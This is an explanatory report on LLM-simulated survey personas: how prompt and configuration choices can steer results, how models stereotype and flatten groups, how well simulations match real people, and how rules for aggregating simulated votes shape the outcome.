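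One of Li and colleagues' sample personas suggests how the drift happens. The persona is a 27-year-old Asian American man in New York, and the model added that he is a liberal, an atheist and a Democrat. When a second model is then asked how he votes, its answer mostly reflects what the first model wrote. Li and colleagues also found that the tone grew more positive with each tier. The life stories were full of words such as "proud", "family" and "community" and rarely mentioned hardship. They think this positive tone contributed to the drift, but they didn't test that by writing gloomier personas.

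The instructions asked for "detailed and unbiased" personas, so they don't obviously explain the drift. Its direction can also differ between models. Li and colleagues found one, Yi-34B, that leaned strongly to the right. Choosing which model writes the personas can therefore mean choosing a political slant, whether or not the designer realizes it.

Designers remain responsible for personas that a model writes for them. They decided to use a model, chose which one, wrote its instructions and accepted the result, when they could have used only the census facts. They also have a duty to check the personas, which they can't hand to the model. This is hard because each persona may be believable on its own. Wyoming does have cheerful, community-minded Democrats, but a set with a thousand of them is wrong, and a designer who reads a dozen biographies will probably miss the error. Comparing the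 whole set with published figures on party, income or unemployment would catch some of these errors.

Model-written detail doesn't always make a simulation worse. *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) compared three designs. The first gave the model only demographics, and the second added the parties' programs and the candidates' backgrounds. In the third, the model placed each persona on a scale from liberal to conservative before voting as that person. For the 2024 election, GPT-4o's average error was 21 percentage points with demographics alone, 26 with the political background and 3.5 when it inferred ideology first. But adding the political background alone halved Llama 3.1 70B's error, from 20 points to 10.

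Here, a single detail that the model supplied brought the totals much closer to reality. The detail was on a fixed scale, and the researchers could check each design against past elections. Even the improved design exaggerated differences between groups. In 2020, men's support for the two parties differed by 2 points in reality and by 47.6 points among the simulated men.

### 252 simulations of the same 85 people

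Wording is one of several choices that designers make, along with the model and its settings. Cummins (2025) measured the combined effect of these choices in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, a study of silicon samples, which are sets of survey answers that a model generates by playing many people.

The first of its two studies used 85 people who had completed two questionnaires. One measured belief in a just world, the idea that people generally get what they deserve. The other compared their gut feelings toward African Americans and European Americans. Cummins simulated these people with nine models, at two or four levels of randomness or reasoning effort depending on the model. The prompts included either no demographics, only age and gender, or an extensive list. They presented the questions all at once, one questionnaire at a time, or one item at a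 time. These choices produced 252 configurations, and a researcher could defend most or all of them.

Among the real people, the two scores had a weak positive correlation of 0.26. In the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. Depending on the configuration, a researcher would have concluded that the two attitudes were strongly related, unrelated or inversely related. Even small changes to the configuration could change the conclusion. One configuration of GPT-3.5 gave 0.24, almost the same as the real people. Raising its temperature, which controls how random the answers are, from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 changed it to zero.

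Some of the apparent error comes from the small sample of 85 people. When Cummins split the real people into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, almost as much as the simulations' typical error of 0.26. But the small sample can't explain why the simulations disagreed so much with one another, since they all simulated the same 85 people. Randomness in the models can't explain much of that disagreement either, because the configurations with a temperature of zero covered the same range.

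Cummins hoped to find settings that generally work but found none. A configuration could do well at ranking people from low to high, reproducing the spread of answers, or recovering the relationship between the two questionnaires, but success at one poorly predicted success at the others. Configurations that ranked people better on just-world belief were, if anything, slightly worse at recovering the relationship.

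One possible reason is that demographic detail helps the model rank people but makes it worse at recovering the relationship between the two questionnaires. More detail helps the model tell people apart, and rankings did improve. But if the model relies on the same few facts, such as a person's politics, to answer both questionnaires, the two sets of answers will be too strongly correlated. The seven configurations that most often beat a comparison with other real people at recovering the relationship used little or no demographic information, so they did well on that measure by hardly simulating individuals.

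Choosing a configuration in advance didn't work either. Cummins picked the one that came closest on half of the people. It was off by 0.003 on that half and by 0.38 on the other.

The second study re-examined a well-known result from Argyle and colleagues, who had given GPT-3 most of an American's answers to an election survey and had it fill in a missing one. They measured how strongly each pair of answers, such as church attendance and vote, went together among the real people and in the simulation. The two sets of measurements correlated at 0.72, which suggested that the model had captured much of how Americans' traits and opinions fit together.

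Cummins repeated this for 500 of the respondents with 66 configurations that varied the model, its settings, the amount of information and the style of the prompt (an interview, a short narrative or a list of bullet points). Agreement with the human data ranged from r = .23 to r = .84, with a median of .58. Thirteen configurations produced no usable figure, partly because models refused to guess people's age, gender or race. With those three questions left out, all 66 produced one, and the range widened to .01–.86.

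The best configuration used GPT-3.5 with a narrative prompt and a high temperature. In the first study, the same model and temperature, with full demographics, was in the worst third at recovering the relationship between the questionnaires. The interview format that worked best for Lutz and colleagues appeared in only two of the ten best configurations here, and also in the worst one. Choosing a configuration on one half of the people and checking it on the other half worked fairly well, at least in this study: agreement fell only from .88 to .80. The larger sample probably helped.

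### Deliberate and unnoticed steering

Cummins warns that this much freedom could let researchers reach "essentially any result", and that it can affect decisions without the decision-maker knowing. In the first case, a designer deliberately tries several wordings and keeps the one whose simulated people give the answer she wants. In the second, the wording changes the result without anyone intending or noticing it.

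A designer can steer the results without noticing, even in a single run, by copying the prompt format from an earlier paper, leaving the settings alone and reporting what comes out. Honest debugging can also steer them. Suppose a designer expects care workers to dislike robots, but 70% of her simulated care workers welcome them. She looks for a mistake and finds that every persona is described as "curious about technology". She removes the phrase, the figure falls to 30% and she stops looking. The phrase was a real flaw, but if the first figure had been 30%, she would not have looked for flaws at all, including any that lowered the figure.

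Designers can make a high result much more likely by trying many configurations and keeping the highest result. Suppose simulated support for a policy averages 50% across all reasonable configurations and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. A designer who runs one configuration has about a 3% chance of getting 69% or more. Running 20 and keeping the highest raises that chance to 44%, if the runs are independent.

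An outsider who sees only "69% support" can't tell which designer produced it, because the prompt, the model and the simulated answers could be identical in both cases. The difference is that one designer discarded 19 runs, and the result shows neither those runs nor her reason for discarding them. Someone who knew the full spread of results could work out that a search was about 15 times more likely than a single try to produce such a figure. But they would have to rerun the simulation in many versions to learn the spread, and even then they couldn't distinguish a designer who wanted a high number from one who kept fixing things until the number looked right.

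Outsiders often lack the material to do even that. *Using AI for User Representation* (Salminen, Amin and Jansen, 2025) reviews 52 articles in which researchers used AI to develop personas, mostly to represent product users. Only 27 included their prompts, and only eight of those gave the model's settings.

For the people a simulation represents, accidental and deliberate steering have the same effect on the decision, but they call for different responses. A designer who steers without noticing will probably welcome being shown that a different wording reverses her result, while one who steers deliberately has a reason to hide this.

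On some questions, a designer cannot get "essentially any result" by changing the persona. In the Korean experiment, GPT-6-sol always chose flexible work over higher leave benefits, with or without a persona, although many real Koreans disagreed. A designer who wanted a different answer would have had to change the model or the question. The model's own tendency overrides the persona on questions like this, which limits the designer's control but doesn't make the simulation more accurate.

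### When simulations match people

Some simulations do match human results well. The most impressive evidence comes from *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. Typically, some participants read one message and others read another or none. GPT-4 answered as a representative sample of Americans under each condition, and the researchers used the differences between conditions to predict the experiments' 469 effects.

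These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. Memorization alone can't explain this, because the correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted when the model's training data ended. The model overestimated the size of the effects, however. On a further set of 15 very large studies, its correlations were lower but still comparable to those of experts' forecasts.

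This success is compatible with the large errors in other experiments, because predicting a difference is easier than predicting a level. Suppose a model overstates support for a carbon tax by 20 points. It predicts 60% support overall and 65% among people who have seen an advertisement, when the true figures are 40% and 45%. The predicted effect of the advertisement, 5 points, is still correct. If the wording of the personas shifted every prediction by the same amount, that bias would cancel out in the same way.

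The effect of a persona's wording won't cancel out if it is larger for some groups than for others. *The AI interviewer* reports that when Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, they recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Designers who simulate different kinds of people are usually looking for interactions, such as a message that persuades young people but annoys older ones.

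A simulation can also get the total right on every question without containing realistic people. Suppose half a town wants both a new road and a new airport, and the other half wants neither. If the simulated residents are split equally among those who want both, only the road, only the airport, and neither, each project will still have the correct 50% support. But half the simulated residents will hold a combination of views that nobody in the town holds.

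Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) looked for this problem in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. They had six models answer 100 questions from each of two American surveys, then measured how far each real person's answers were from those of the nearest simulated person. All six models left larger gaps than a procedure that picked each answer at random in the proportions real people had given, though that procedure had the advantage of knowing those proportions. Even two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, barely beat it on one survey. A poorly worded prompt is unlikely to be the cause, since every simulation mixed several wordings.

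Human data on related questions makes simulations more accurate. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) built simulated players using people's choices in a few simple games, then used them to predict how people would first play 1,500 new ones. On average, these predictions were more accurate than those of standard game theory or unadapted models. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, which brought its predictions 36% closer to people's answers in studies outside its training data.

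Simulations of individuals have done best when those individuals described themselves. Park, Zou and colleagues report in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* that adding survey data to simulations based on two-hour interviews raised the score from 83% to 86%. The researchers still chose what to ask, but they had to make up far less than someone writing a persona for a stranger.

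## Do simulated people turn into stereotypes?

If a designer describes a persona only as "a deaf woman in her forties", the model fills in the rest from what it has learned about deaf women.

### Misportrayal, flattening and essentializing

Misportrayal means giving an outsider's picture of a group. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) had GPT-4 discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision. The answer included the phrase "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Sighted people may imagine that poor eyesight affects a person's opinions on everything, but a blind voter may want to talk about visas without mentioning their eyesight.

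Flattening means portraying a group as less varied than it is. When models described being nonbinary in America, they often wrote about how hard it is when people ignore your pronouns, as if every nonbinary person used "they". One real respondent used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about disputes over who counts as nonbinary.

Essentializing means treating an identity as the cause of whatever a person thinks. In the American survey data that Chen and colleagues used, political views explain about 10% of the variation in whether people think men should earn the money and women should look after the home, compared with 60–69% in the models' answers.

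Flattening can cause essentializing, because removing the variety within groups can increase the differences between them. Suppose a country has equal numbers of rural and urban people, and 60% of the rural people and 40% of the urban people support a policy. Where people live then explains 4% of the variance in their support. If every simulated person gives their group's most common answer, all the rural personas support the policy, all the urban ones oppose it, and where they live explains 100% of the variance. Chen and colleagues call their finding the opposite of flattening, but they use "flattening" to mean a loss of differences between groups.

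### Where the outsider's view comes from

Wang and colleagues trace misportrayal to training text, which rarely records who wrote it. A blind man who posts about his football team has no reason to mention that he is blind, so nothing links his post to blind people. Sighted people may have written at least as much of the text containing the words "blind person" as blind people have. When a prompt names a group, the model therefore draws on a mix of what outsiders say about the group and what its members say.

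They argue that flattening comes from training, because rewarding a model for predicting the text that comes next favors common answers over rare ones. But under the usual scoring rule, a model gets the best average score when its probabilities match real frequencies. If 70% of writers say yes and 30% say no, a model that gives "yes" a 70% chance scores better on average than one that gives it 99%. So this stage of training shouldn't remove minority opinions by itself.

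Flattening more likely comes from later tuning, in which developers steer a model toward the answers they want. Wang and colleagues suspect that tuning explains why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave especially uniform answers. If they are right, flattening may be easier to fix than misportrayal, because developers can change how they tune a model but can't easily find out who wrote its training text.

### Comparing models with 3,200 people

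To test for misportrayal, Wang and colleagues chose 16 identities, such as Black woman, Baby Boomer and person with ADHD. For each one, they recruited 100 Americans with that identity and 100 without it. Members answered as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Everyone wrote free-form answers about life in America or political issues, and some also judged or reworded short messages. Four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models) then answered each question 100 times under each identity.

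The researchers used six measures to check whether a model's answers were closer to the members' answers or the outsiders'. Some measures compared words, others compared meaning, and others placed each answer on a five-point scale. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons for each group on the question about life in America. The models were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 of the 24 for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On politics, they were closer to outsiders in slightly more than half of the comparisons for women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision, and in two-thirds for nonbinary people. There was no such effect when the task was to judge or reword messages.

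Wang and colleagues suggest that the affected groups are those whom outsiders mention more than members do. White Americans seldom bring up their own race, and other people often discuss nonbinary people and people with impaired vision. They proposed this after seeing the results, so the experiment doesn't test it.

The counts show how often the models resembled outsiders but not how much, and in many cases members' and outsiders' answers didn't differ significantly. Some participants had probably used a chatbot. One of the researchers checked eight sets of 100 answers by hand and suspected chatbot use by eight outsiders writing as women but no women, and by six outsiders writing as nonbinary people but only two nonbinary people. This would make outsiders look more like the models, especially on measures that use the single closest human answer. The researchers didn't check the answers about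 impaired vision this way.

The evidence of flattening is stronger. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question and by nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the scale.

Models may also portray some groups as more uniform than others. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had ChatGPT write 52,000 very short texts about American men and women of four ethnic groups. Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by a third of a standard deviation. The difference was almost as large for Asian Americans and about half as large for Hispanic Americans. The difference between women and men was very small. The texts were mostly stories and biographies, so they show how the model describes a group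 rather than how it answers as a member of one.

Wang and colleagues tried several remedies. Replacing "a Black woman" with a name such as Ebony Washington usually brought the answers closer to those of real Black women, which fits the finding that names make self-descriptions less stereotyped. Names helped White personas less, and a name can't show that someone is blind or nonbinary. Raising the temperature made GPT-4's answers more varied, but at 1.4 it began to write nonsense, and three of the four measures of variety stayed below the human level.

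Demographic labels turned out to be unnecessary for designers who only want a wide range of ideas. In most models, personas made of random facts, such as having a cat named George, produced at least as much variety as personas with demographic labels. But random facts don't help a designer who wants to know what a particular group, such as blind people, thinks.

### Stereotypes that sound like praise

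A stereotype doesn't have to be insulting. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 Americans six questions about themselves, such as what their average day is like and what values guide them. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions while playing personas with those people's demographics. Each model played each person at four levels of detail, from race alone to a profile that added age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status, for a total of 1,512 personas.

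The researchers looked for words that were significantly more common in each group's texts than in texts by or for White people. The table lists some of them.

| Group | Words typical of the models' personas | Words typical of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Atlanta, resilience, justice, jazz | skills, analytical, career, tech |
| Native American | ancestor, elders, wisdom, land | learn, business, festival, morals |
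| Asian | immigrant, heritage, San Francisco, kimchi | math, patient, anime, games |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, roots, heritage | technical, science, lord, design |

The models' personas also sounded happier than real people. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average tone of the Hispanic personas was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for real Hispanic participants. A designer who screened these texts for hostile language would miss that they reduce people's lives to resilience and cultural pride.

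The comparison isn't quite even, because every prompt stated the persona's race, while the survey didn't ask people to write about theirs. People might mention their heritage more if a question began with it. But prompts for White personas also named a race and produced fewer racial or cultural terms. Designers who use demographic personas will also name attributes like race, so the test resembles what they do.

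A simulated person can get the facts right and still speak in a stereotyped manner. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, a 2025 study, asked caregivers to judge a persona with Down syndrome. They accepted the content as accurate because the system drew on reference material, but they objected to its long, formal speech and to its constant positivity, which they recognized as a stereotype. The caregivers' own view of how people with Down syndrome talk is also partly an outsider's view.

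A model may also give a group cheerful personas without rating the group highly. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared how 193 people and five open models rated 50 groups. The models rated groups such as Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than people did, and groups such as straight White men more positively.

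### Measuring caricature

Researchers often have no human answers to compare with a simulation. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposes a test for caricature that needs only the model's own output. It defines a caricature as a portrait that distinguishes its subject from others and exaggerates the distinguishing features.

They first have a model write comments on a topic, such as computers, as a nonbinary person and as "a person". They then train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. If it can't, the persona has had no detectable effect, so the comments can't be a caricature.

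If the classifier succeeds, they measure exaggeration. They have the model write as the nonbinary person with no topic, and find the words that distinguish this text from a generic person's comments on computers. Those words define a line in a numerical space of meanings, running from talk about computers to talk about being nonbinary. Each set of texts gets a position on this line, and the score is

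exaggeration = (persona on topic − generic person on topic) ÷ (persona with no topic − generic person on topic).

A score of 0 means the nonbinary persona discusses computers as a generic person would, and a score of 1 means it talks about being nonbinary as much as it does when given no topic. For example, if the three positions are 0.3 for the persona on the topic, 0.1 for the generic person and 0.5 for the persona with no topic, the score is (0.3 − 0.1) ÷ (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5.

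When Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on simulated forum posts, nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas scored highest for caricature. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health or relationships produced more caricature than specific questions did. A designer who asks personas what they want from health care may therefore get more caricature than one who asks whether a hospital should replace its night nurses.

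The test can miss stereotypes. Simulated women scored low, although one wrote happily about her new vacuum cleaner. The test may also count realistic answers as stereotypes. It uses no human answers, so it can't show whether real nonbinary people would also bring up their identity more often than a generic person does.

Chen and colleagues' more recent test does use human answers, and it found exaggeration in multiple-choice surveys as well. When asked whether the government or individuals should be responsible for people's livelihoods, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's simulations of them differed by 74. In the data from 63 countries, 28% of the comparisons between groups showed a gap of at most 10 points among people and at least 25 in the simulation. Designers who relied on these answers would try to balance the interests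 of groups that barely disagree.

Exaggeration may also grow when personas interact. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) places caricatured personas in a simulated social network and argues that the way designers build the personas drives polarization in the network.

### Correct totals, missing people

A simulation can avoid visible caricature and still leave people out. Kumagae and Kaneko express this as a number, the respondent coverage gap (RCG). Each person, real or simulated, has a list of answers. The distance between two people is the average difference between their answers, which for yes-or-no questions is the share on which they disagree. Then

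RCG = d₉₅(real → simulated) ÷ d₉₅(real → real).

The numerator of the RCG is the 95th percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest simulated person. The denominator is the same percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest other real person. The 95th percentile makes the score depend on people with poor matches, but not on the few most unusual ones. An RCG of 1 means the simulated people cover the real ones as well as another sample of real people would, and a higher score means some real people have no close match.

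Here is a small example with ten yes-or-no questions.

| Person | Answers to questions 1–10 |
|---|---|
| Ana (real) | N Y Y Y Y Y Y Y Y Y |
| Bruno (real) | Y N Y Y Y Y Y Y Y Y |
| Clara (real) | Y N N N N N N N N N |
| Duarte (real) | N Y N N N N N N N N |
| Simulated person 1 | Y Y Y Y Y N N N N N |
| Simulated person 2 | N N N N N Y Y Y Y Y |
| Simulated person 3 | Y N Y N Y N Y N Y N |
| Simulated person 4 | N Y N Y N Y N Y N Y |

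On every question, two of the four real people and two of the four simulated people say yes, so the totals match. But the real town has two camps, and none of the simulated people belong to either. Ana differs from Bruno on only two questions, and from the closest simulated person on four. The same is true of the other three real people, so the RCG is 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2.

Kumagae and Kaneko calculated the score for hundreds of groups of Americans, such as women in their thirties, using 100 real and 100 simulated people at a time. They also scored three statistical procedures: the one that draws each answer independently in the human proportions, one that assumes each group contains two types of people, and a copula, which also reproduces how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are correlated.

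| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey | American election survey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.272 | 1.370 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.218 | 1.353 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 1.347 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.199 | 1.332 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.346 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.275 | 1.277 |
| Independent answers | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Two types of people | 1.105 | 1.143 |
| Copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |
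| Another sample of real people | 1.001 | 1.000 |

Kumagae and Kaneko also fitted the procedures to 100 people outside the sample being matched. Every language model still did worse than every procedure, except that Llama nearly tied with the independent-answers procedure on the election survey.

Wrong totals explain part of the gap. After Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match the human totals in each group, the scores fell to 1.13–1.15 on one survey and 1.18–1.23 on the other. These scores were better than those for independent answers but worse than those for the other two procedures, so the models were also combining answers in ways that real people don't.

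Simulating more people improves the results only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, three open models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while independent answers reached 1.00.

Measuring in the other direction, from each simulated person to the nearest real one, shows that models fail in different ways. Llama's simulated people crowded around typical respondents, leaving the others without a match, which is a form of flattening. On the election survey, some of Qwen's simulated people were unlike anyone in the real sample. More reasoning increased crowding around typical respondents in the two models that Kumagae and Kaneko tested.

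The score doesn't show which people have no match. But it compares people only with simulated members of their own group, so those without a match think differently from the simulated members of their group. A designer who checks the totals for each group won't notice that these people are missing from the simulation.

### How a stereotype can look like inclusion

A designer who notices that her personas include no deaf people can add "You are deaf" to some of them, but those personas may then express the opinions that hearing people attribute to deaf people. Anyone who checks the list by category will find deaf people included, so there will seem to be no need to ask a deaf person, as somebody might have done if the gap were still visible.

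A simulated person can turn into a stereotype even if the designer doesn't believe the stereotype, because she supplies only the name of the group. She may also have trouble noticing it. Cheng and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people believe stereotypes more readily about groups they have little experience with. Those are also the groups a designer is most likely to simulate instead of asking people she knows.

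Leaving out the label also affects the answers, because the model then responds as its default person. So the designer has some control over how strongly a group's identity shapes its simulated opinions. She exercises it, perhaps unknowingly, when she chooses whether to use a label, a name instead, or neither, and how broad a question to ask.

Users can easily mistake such a system for contact with real people. *FocusGen* (2026) describes a simulated focus group for visual designers. One designer who tried it called it a good way to "understand how people think without directly conducting user research". Its developers acknowledge that they hadn't shown that the simulated preferences match those of any real group.

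### Newer models and richer personas

Greater model capability hasn't removed these faults so far, although it's fair to object that the earliest studies used models hardly anyone would now choose. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied opinions to demographics more tightly than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. In the Korean experiment with GPT-6-sol, a much newer model, pairs of personas from the same demographic group gave identical answers 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for pairs of real people.

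None of this shows that better models must fail. Most developers don't train models to represent groups accurately, and Wang and colleagues' argument doesn't cover models trained on text that records its authors' identities. Kumagae and Kaneko didn't test models trained on survey answers, which might cover people better.

Richer personas are a more promising solution. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that simulated personality scores come closer to human norms as profiles become more detailed and realistic, and attributes most of the reported problems to a lack of detail. This makes sense for essentializing in particular, because a persona that contains only an identity gives the model nothing else to distinguish people by. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists essentializing among errors in how researchers interpret simulations,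 and a better model won't stop a designer from treating an identity label as a full description of a person.

In the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, giving the models a full profile instead of race alone closed about a third of the gap in variety between the models' texts and people's. It also removed about 40% of the excess difference between racial groups, but the racial and cultural vocabulary remained.

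Detail can also remove real differences. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how much simulated people's answers differed between countries, and compared this with the differences between real people. Across four open models and two questionnaires, prompts that named only the country produced differences 184–501% as large as the real ones. Profiles with many details about personality, beliefs and lifestyle produced differences only 14–59% as large. Yet the detailed profiles usually came closest to each country's real answers on the standard measures, so a designer who relied on those measures would have chosen them.

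Chae and colleagues point out that the attributes in the detailed profiles came from the same list for every country, so a simulated Kenyan was as likely as a simulated German to have any given belief or hobby. That alone would make the countries look alike, so the result is evidence only against detail that doesn't fit the population.

The source of the detail matters most. The simulations built on two-hour interviews used details from the people being simulated. *FocusGen* also gives each simulated person a life story, but a language model writes it from demographic attributes. Such stories can reduce flattening by making two deaf personas differ from each other. But both personas may still reflect what hearing people write about deafness, and to correct that, the designer needs details that come from deaf people.

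## How far does the method of combining simulated views decide the result?

A designer still has to combine the personas' answers into one, even if she has avoided every fault described so far and each persona answers exactly as the people it represents would.

### Nine personas and four rules

The hospital in Teresa's question is choosing between three plans for its night shift. Under plan A, robots replace the night nurses. Under plan B, the nurses stay and robots do the lifting and deliveries. Under plan C, the hospital carries on without robots. Of nine personas, four rank A over B over C, three rank C over B over A, and two rank B over C over A.

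The designer could use any of four common rules. Plurality counts only first choices. A runoff drops the option with the fewest first choices and holds a second vote between the other two. Pairwise comparison selects the option that beats each of the others in a two-way vote, if one exists. Borda scoring gives two points for a first place and one for a second place.

| Rule | Nine personas | Winner | With two more who rank C over B over A | Winner |
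|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 4, C 3, B 2 | A | C 5, A 4, B 2 | C |
| Runoff | C beats A 5–4 | C | C beats A 7–4 | C |
| Pairwise | B beats A 5–4 and C 6–3 | B | B beats A 7–4 and C 6–5 | B |
| Borda | B 11, A 8, C 8 | B | B 13, C 12, A 8 | B |

Each plan wins under at least one rule, and each result is defensible. A is the most common first choice, C has a majority once B is eliminated, and B would beat either of the others one-on-one and is nobody's last choice. The designer could report any of the three as what people want without changing any answers.

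The right-hand columns show what can happen when she tries to improve her list of personas. Suppose she decides that the night worker, one of the three personas who rank C first, should be split into a nurse, a porter and a security guard. If all three rank the plans as the night worker did, C gains two votes and overtakes A under plurality. She could prevent this by giving each a third of a vote, but that is right only if night workers should have one vote in total.

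Splitting a group can also weaken it. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism, the view that we should judge acts by how much welfare they produce, and 10% confident in egoism. If she divides the 90% equally among ten versions of utilitarianism, each gets 9%. Under a rule of following the single most likely theory, she would then follow egoism.

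In the hospital example, Borda scoring gives the same winner after the designer adds the two personas, but adding options can change the winner. Suppose she adds two inferior versions of plan C, such as ones with older beds, and every persona ranks them directly below C. With five options, a first place is worth four points, and C now beats B by 26 to 23, even though six of the nine personas still prefer B to C.

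With only two options, all four rules amount to a majority vote and give the same result. But someone has often already reduced a longer list of options to two. In their Korean survey experiment, Jang and colleagues turned questions that had offered the public five to nine options into two-way choices.

### How the order of votes can decide the winner

Plan B wins a series of two-way votes in any order, because it beats both of the other plans. In some cases, no option beats all the others. Suppose the hospital can spend its savings on day nurses, a new scanner or higher wages, and three personas rank these as follows.

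| Persona | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nurses | Scanner | Wages |
| 2 | Scanner | Wages | Nurses |
| 3 | Wages | Nurses | Scanner |

Nurses beat the scanner 2–1, the scanner beats wages 2–1, and wages beat nurses 2–1. If the designer holds a vote between two options and then another between the winner and the third, the third option wins, so she can choose the result by choosing the order of the votes.

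A longer series of votes can produce an even worse result. Suppose she adds a used scanner that costs as much as the new one, and every persona ranks it just below the new one. She first puts the new scanner against nurses, and nurses win. Wages then beat nurses, and the used scanner beats wages with the votes of personas 1 and 2. The hospital buys the used scanner, although all three personas prefer the new one.

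McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that this power is very general. In the model, options are points in a space with axes such as spending and staffing, and each voter prefers whichever point is closer to her own ideal. With two or more dimensions, there is almost never a point that beats or ties every other in a majority vote. When no such point exists, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. Someone who sets the agenda can then get almost any outcome, if she knows everyone's preferences and people vote sincerely on each pair. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to a much wider range of preferences and showed that everyone can like the outcome less than some alternative, as with the used scanner.

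Experiments with real committees also found a strong effect. Plott and Levine became interested in the problem through their flying club, whose members had to choose a fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting, with a few hundred possible fleets still under consideration. In the experiments reported in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), committees eliminated options through a set sequence of votes, and members had little chance to talk. Plott and Levine concluded that controlling the agenda is enough to control the decision in some circumstances, but they didn't yet know how wide a range.

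In *Communication and Agenda Influence*, Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) designed a further experiment to encourage discussion, which might be expected to weaken the agenda's influence. The agenda was still the predominant factor in what the groups chose.

Real agenda setters face limits. In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) define the yolk, a central region of McKelvey's map, as the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters in half. The smaller the yolk, the more votes it takes to move the outcome away from the center, and the more wildly the proposals must swing along the way. They conclude that plausible agendas will probably end near the center. British and American parliamentary procedure also normally puts the status quo in the final vote, so a proposal can win only if a majority prefers it.

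Voters who know the whole agenda can protect themselves by looking ahead. Suppose the hospital announces a vote between nurses and the scanner, with the winner to face wages. Persona 1 can see that nurses would go on to lose to wages, so it votes for the scanner, its second choice, and the scanner wins. The order still affects the result, but saving an option for the last vote no longer guarantees that it wins.

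Voters who look ahead are less protected when the setter can adapt the agenda between votes. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, model a setter who makes one proposal at a time and tailors each to the result of the last vote. Even when voters look ahead, the setter always gets her favorite outcome, whatever policy was in place at the start. This result requires a condition on preferences that holds when the range of possible policies is rich enough.

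A designer who uses personas avoids several of these limits. She can learn their preferences in advance by asking each one about every pair of options. If she puts each vote in a separate prompt, the personas can't take later votes into account, because each prompt contains only the current one. She can also run a thousand votes with little effort. But an honest designer can just as easily check for cycles. Ten options need only 45 two-way comparisons, and the full set of results shows whether the order of votes could have changed the winner.

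### Whose answers count for more

Weighting by head count gives each persona one vote, or a weight that reflects how many people it represents. Someone still has to choose which population to match, so the method is less neutral than it sounds.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), an older system, made that choice explicit. It starts with data that people from different groups have already labeled, for example by rating how toxic online comments are. The user decides how many jury seats go to people with particular characteristics. The system models each labeler, fills the seats at random with labelers who have those characteristics, and predicts how each would rate a new example. It repeats this many times, averages the ratings within each jury, and reports the median of those averages.

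Suppose a comment insults a group whose members would rate its toxicity 3 out of 4 on average, other people would rate it 1, and the site removes anything above 2. On a jury of 12, giving the insulted group four seats produces an average of 1.67 and the comment stays up, while giving it eight seats produces an average of 2.33 and the site removes the comment. The user's choice of seats therefore decides the outcome on comments that divide the groups. The seats are visible, though, so other people can dispute them, and the simulated jurors are based on labels that real people gave.

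Weighting simulated personas differently sometimes barely changes the result. Jang and colleagues used equal numbers of personas from each demographic group, then reweighted GPT-6-sol's answers to four environmental questions to match the composition of the human survey. The average distance from real groups' answers fell only from 25.0 to 24.2 points. When most personas give the same answer, changing their weights has little effect on the total.

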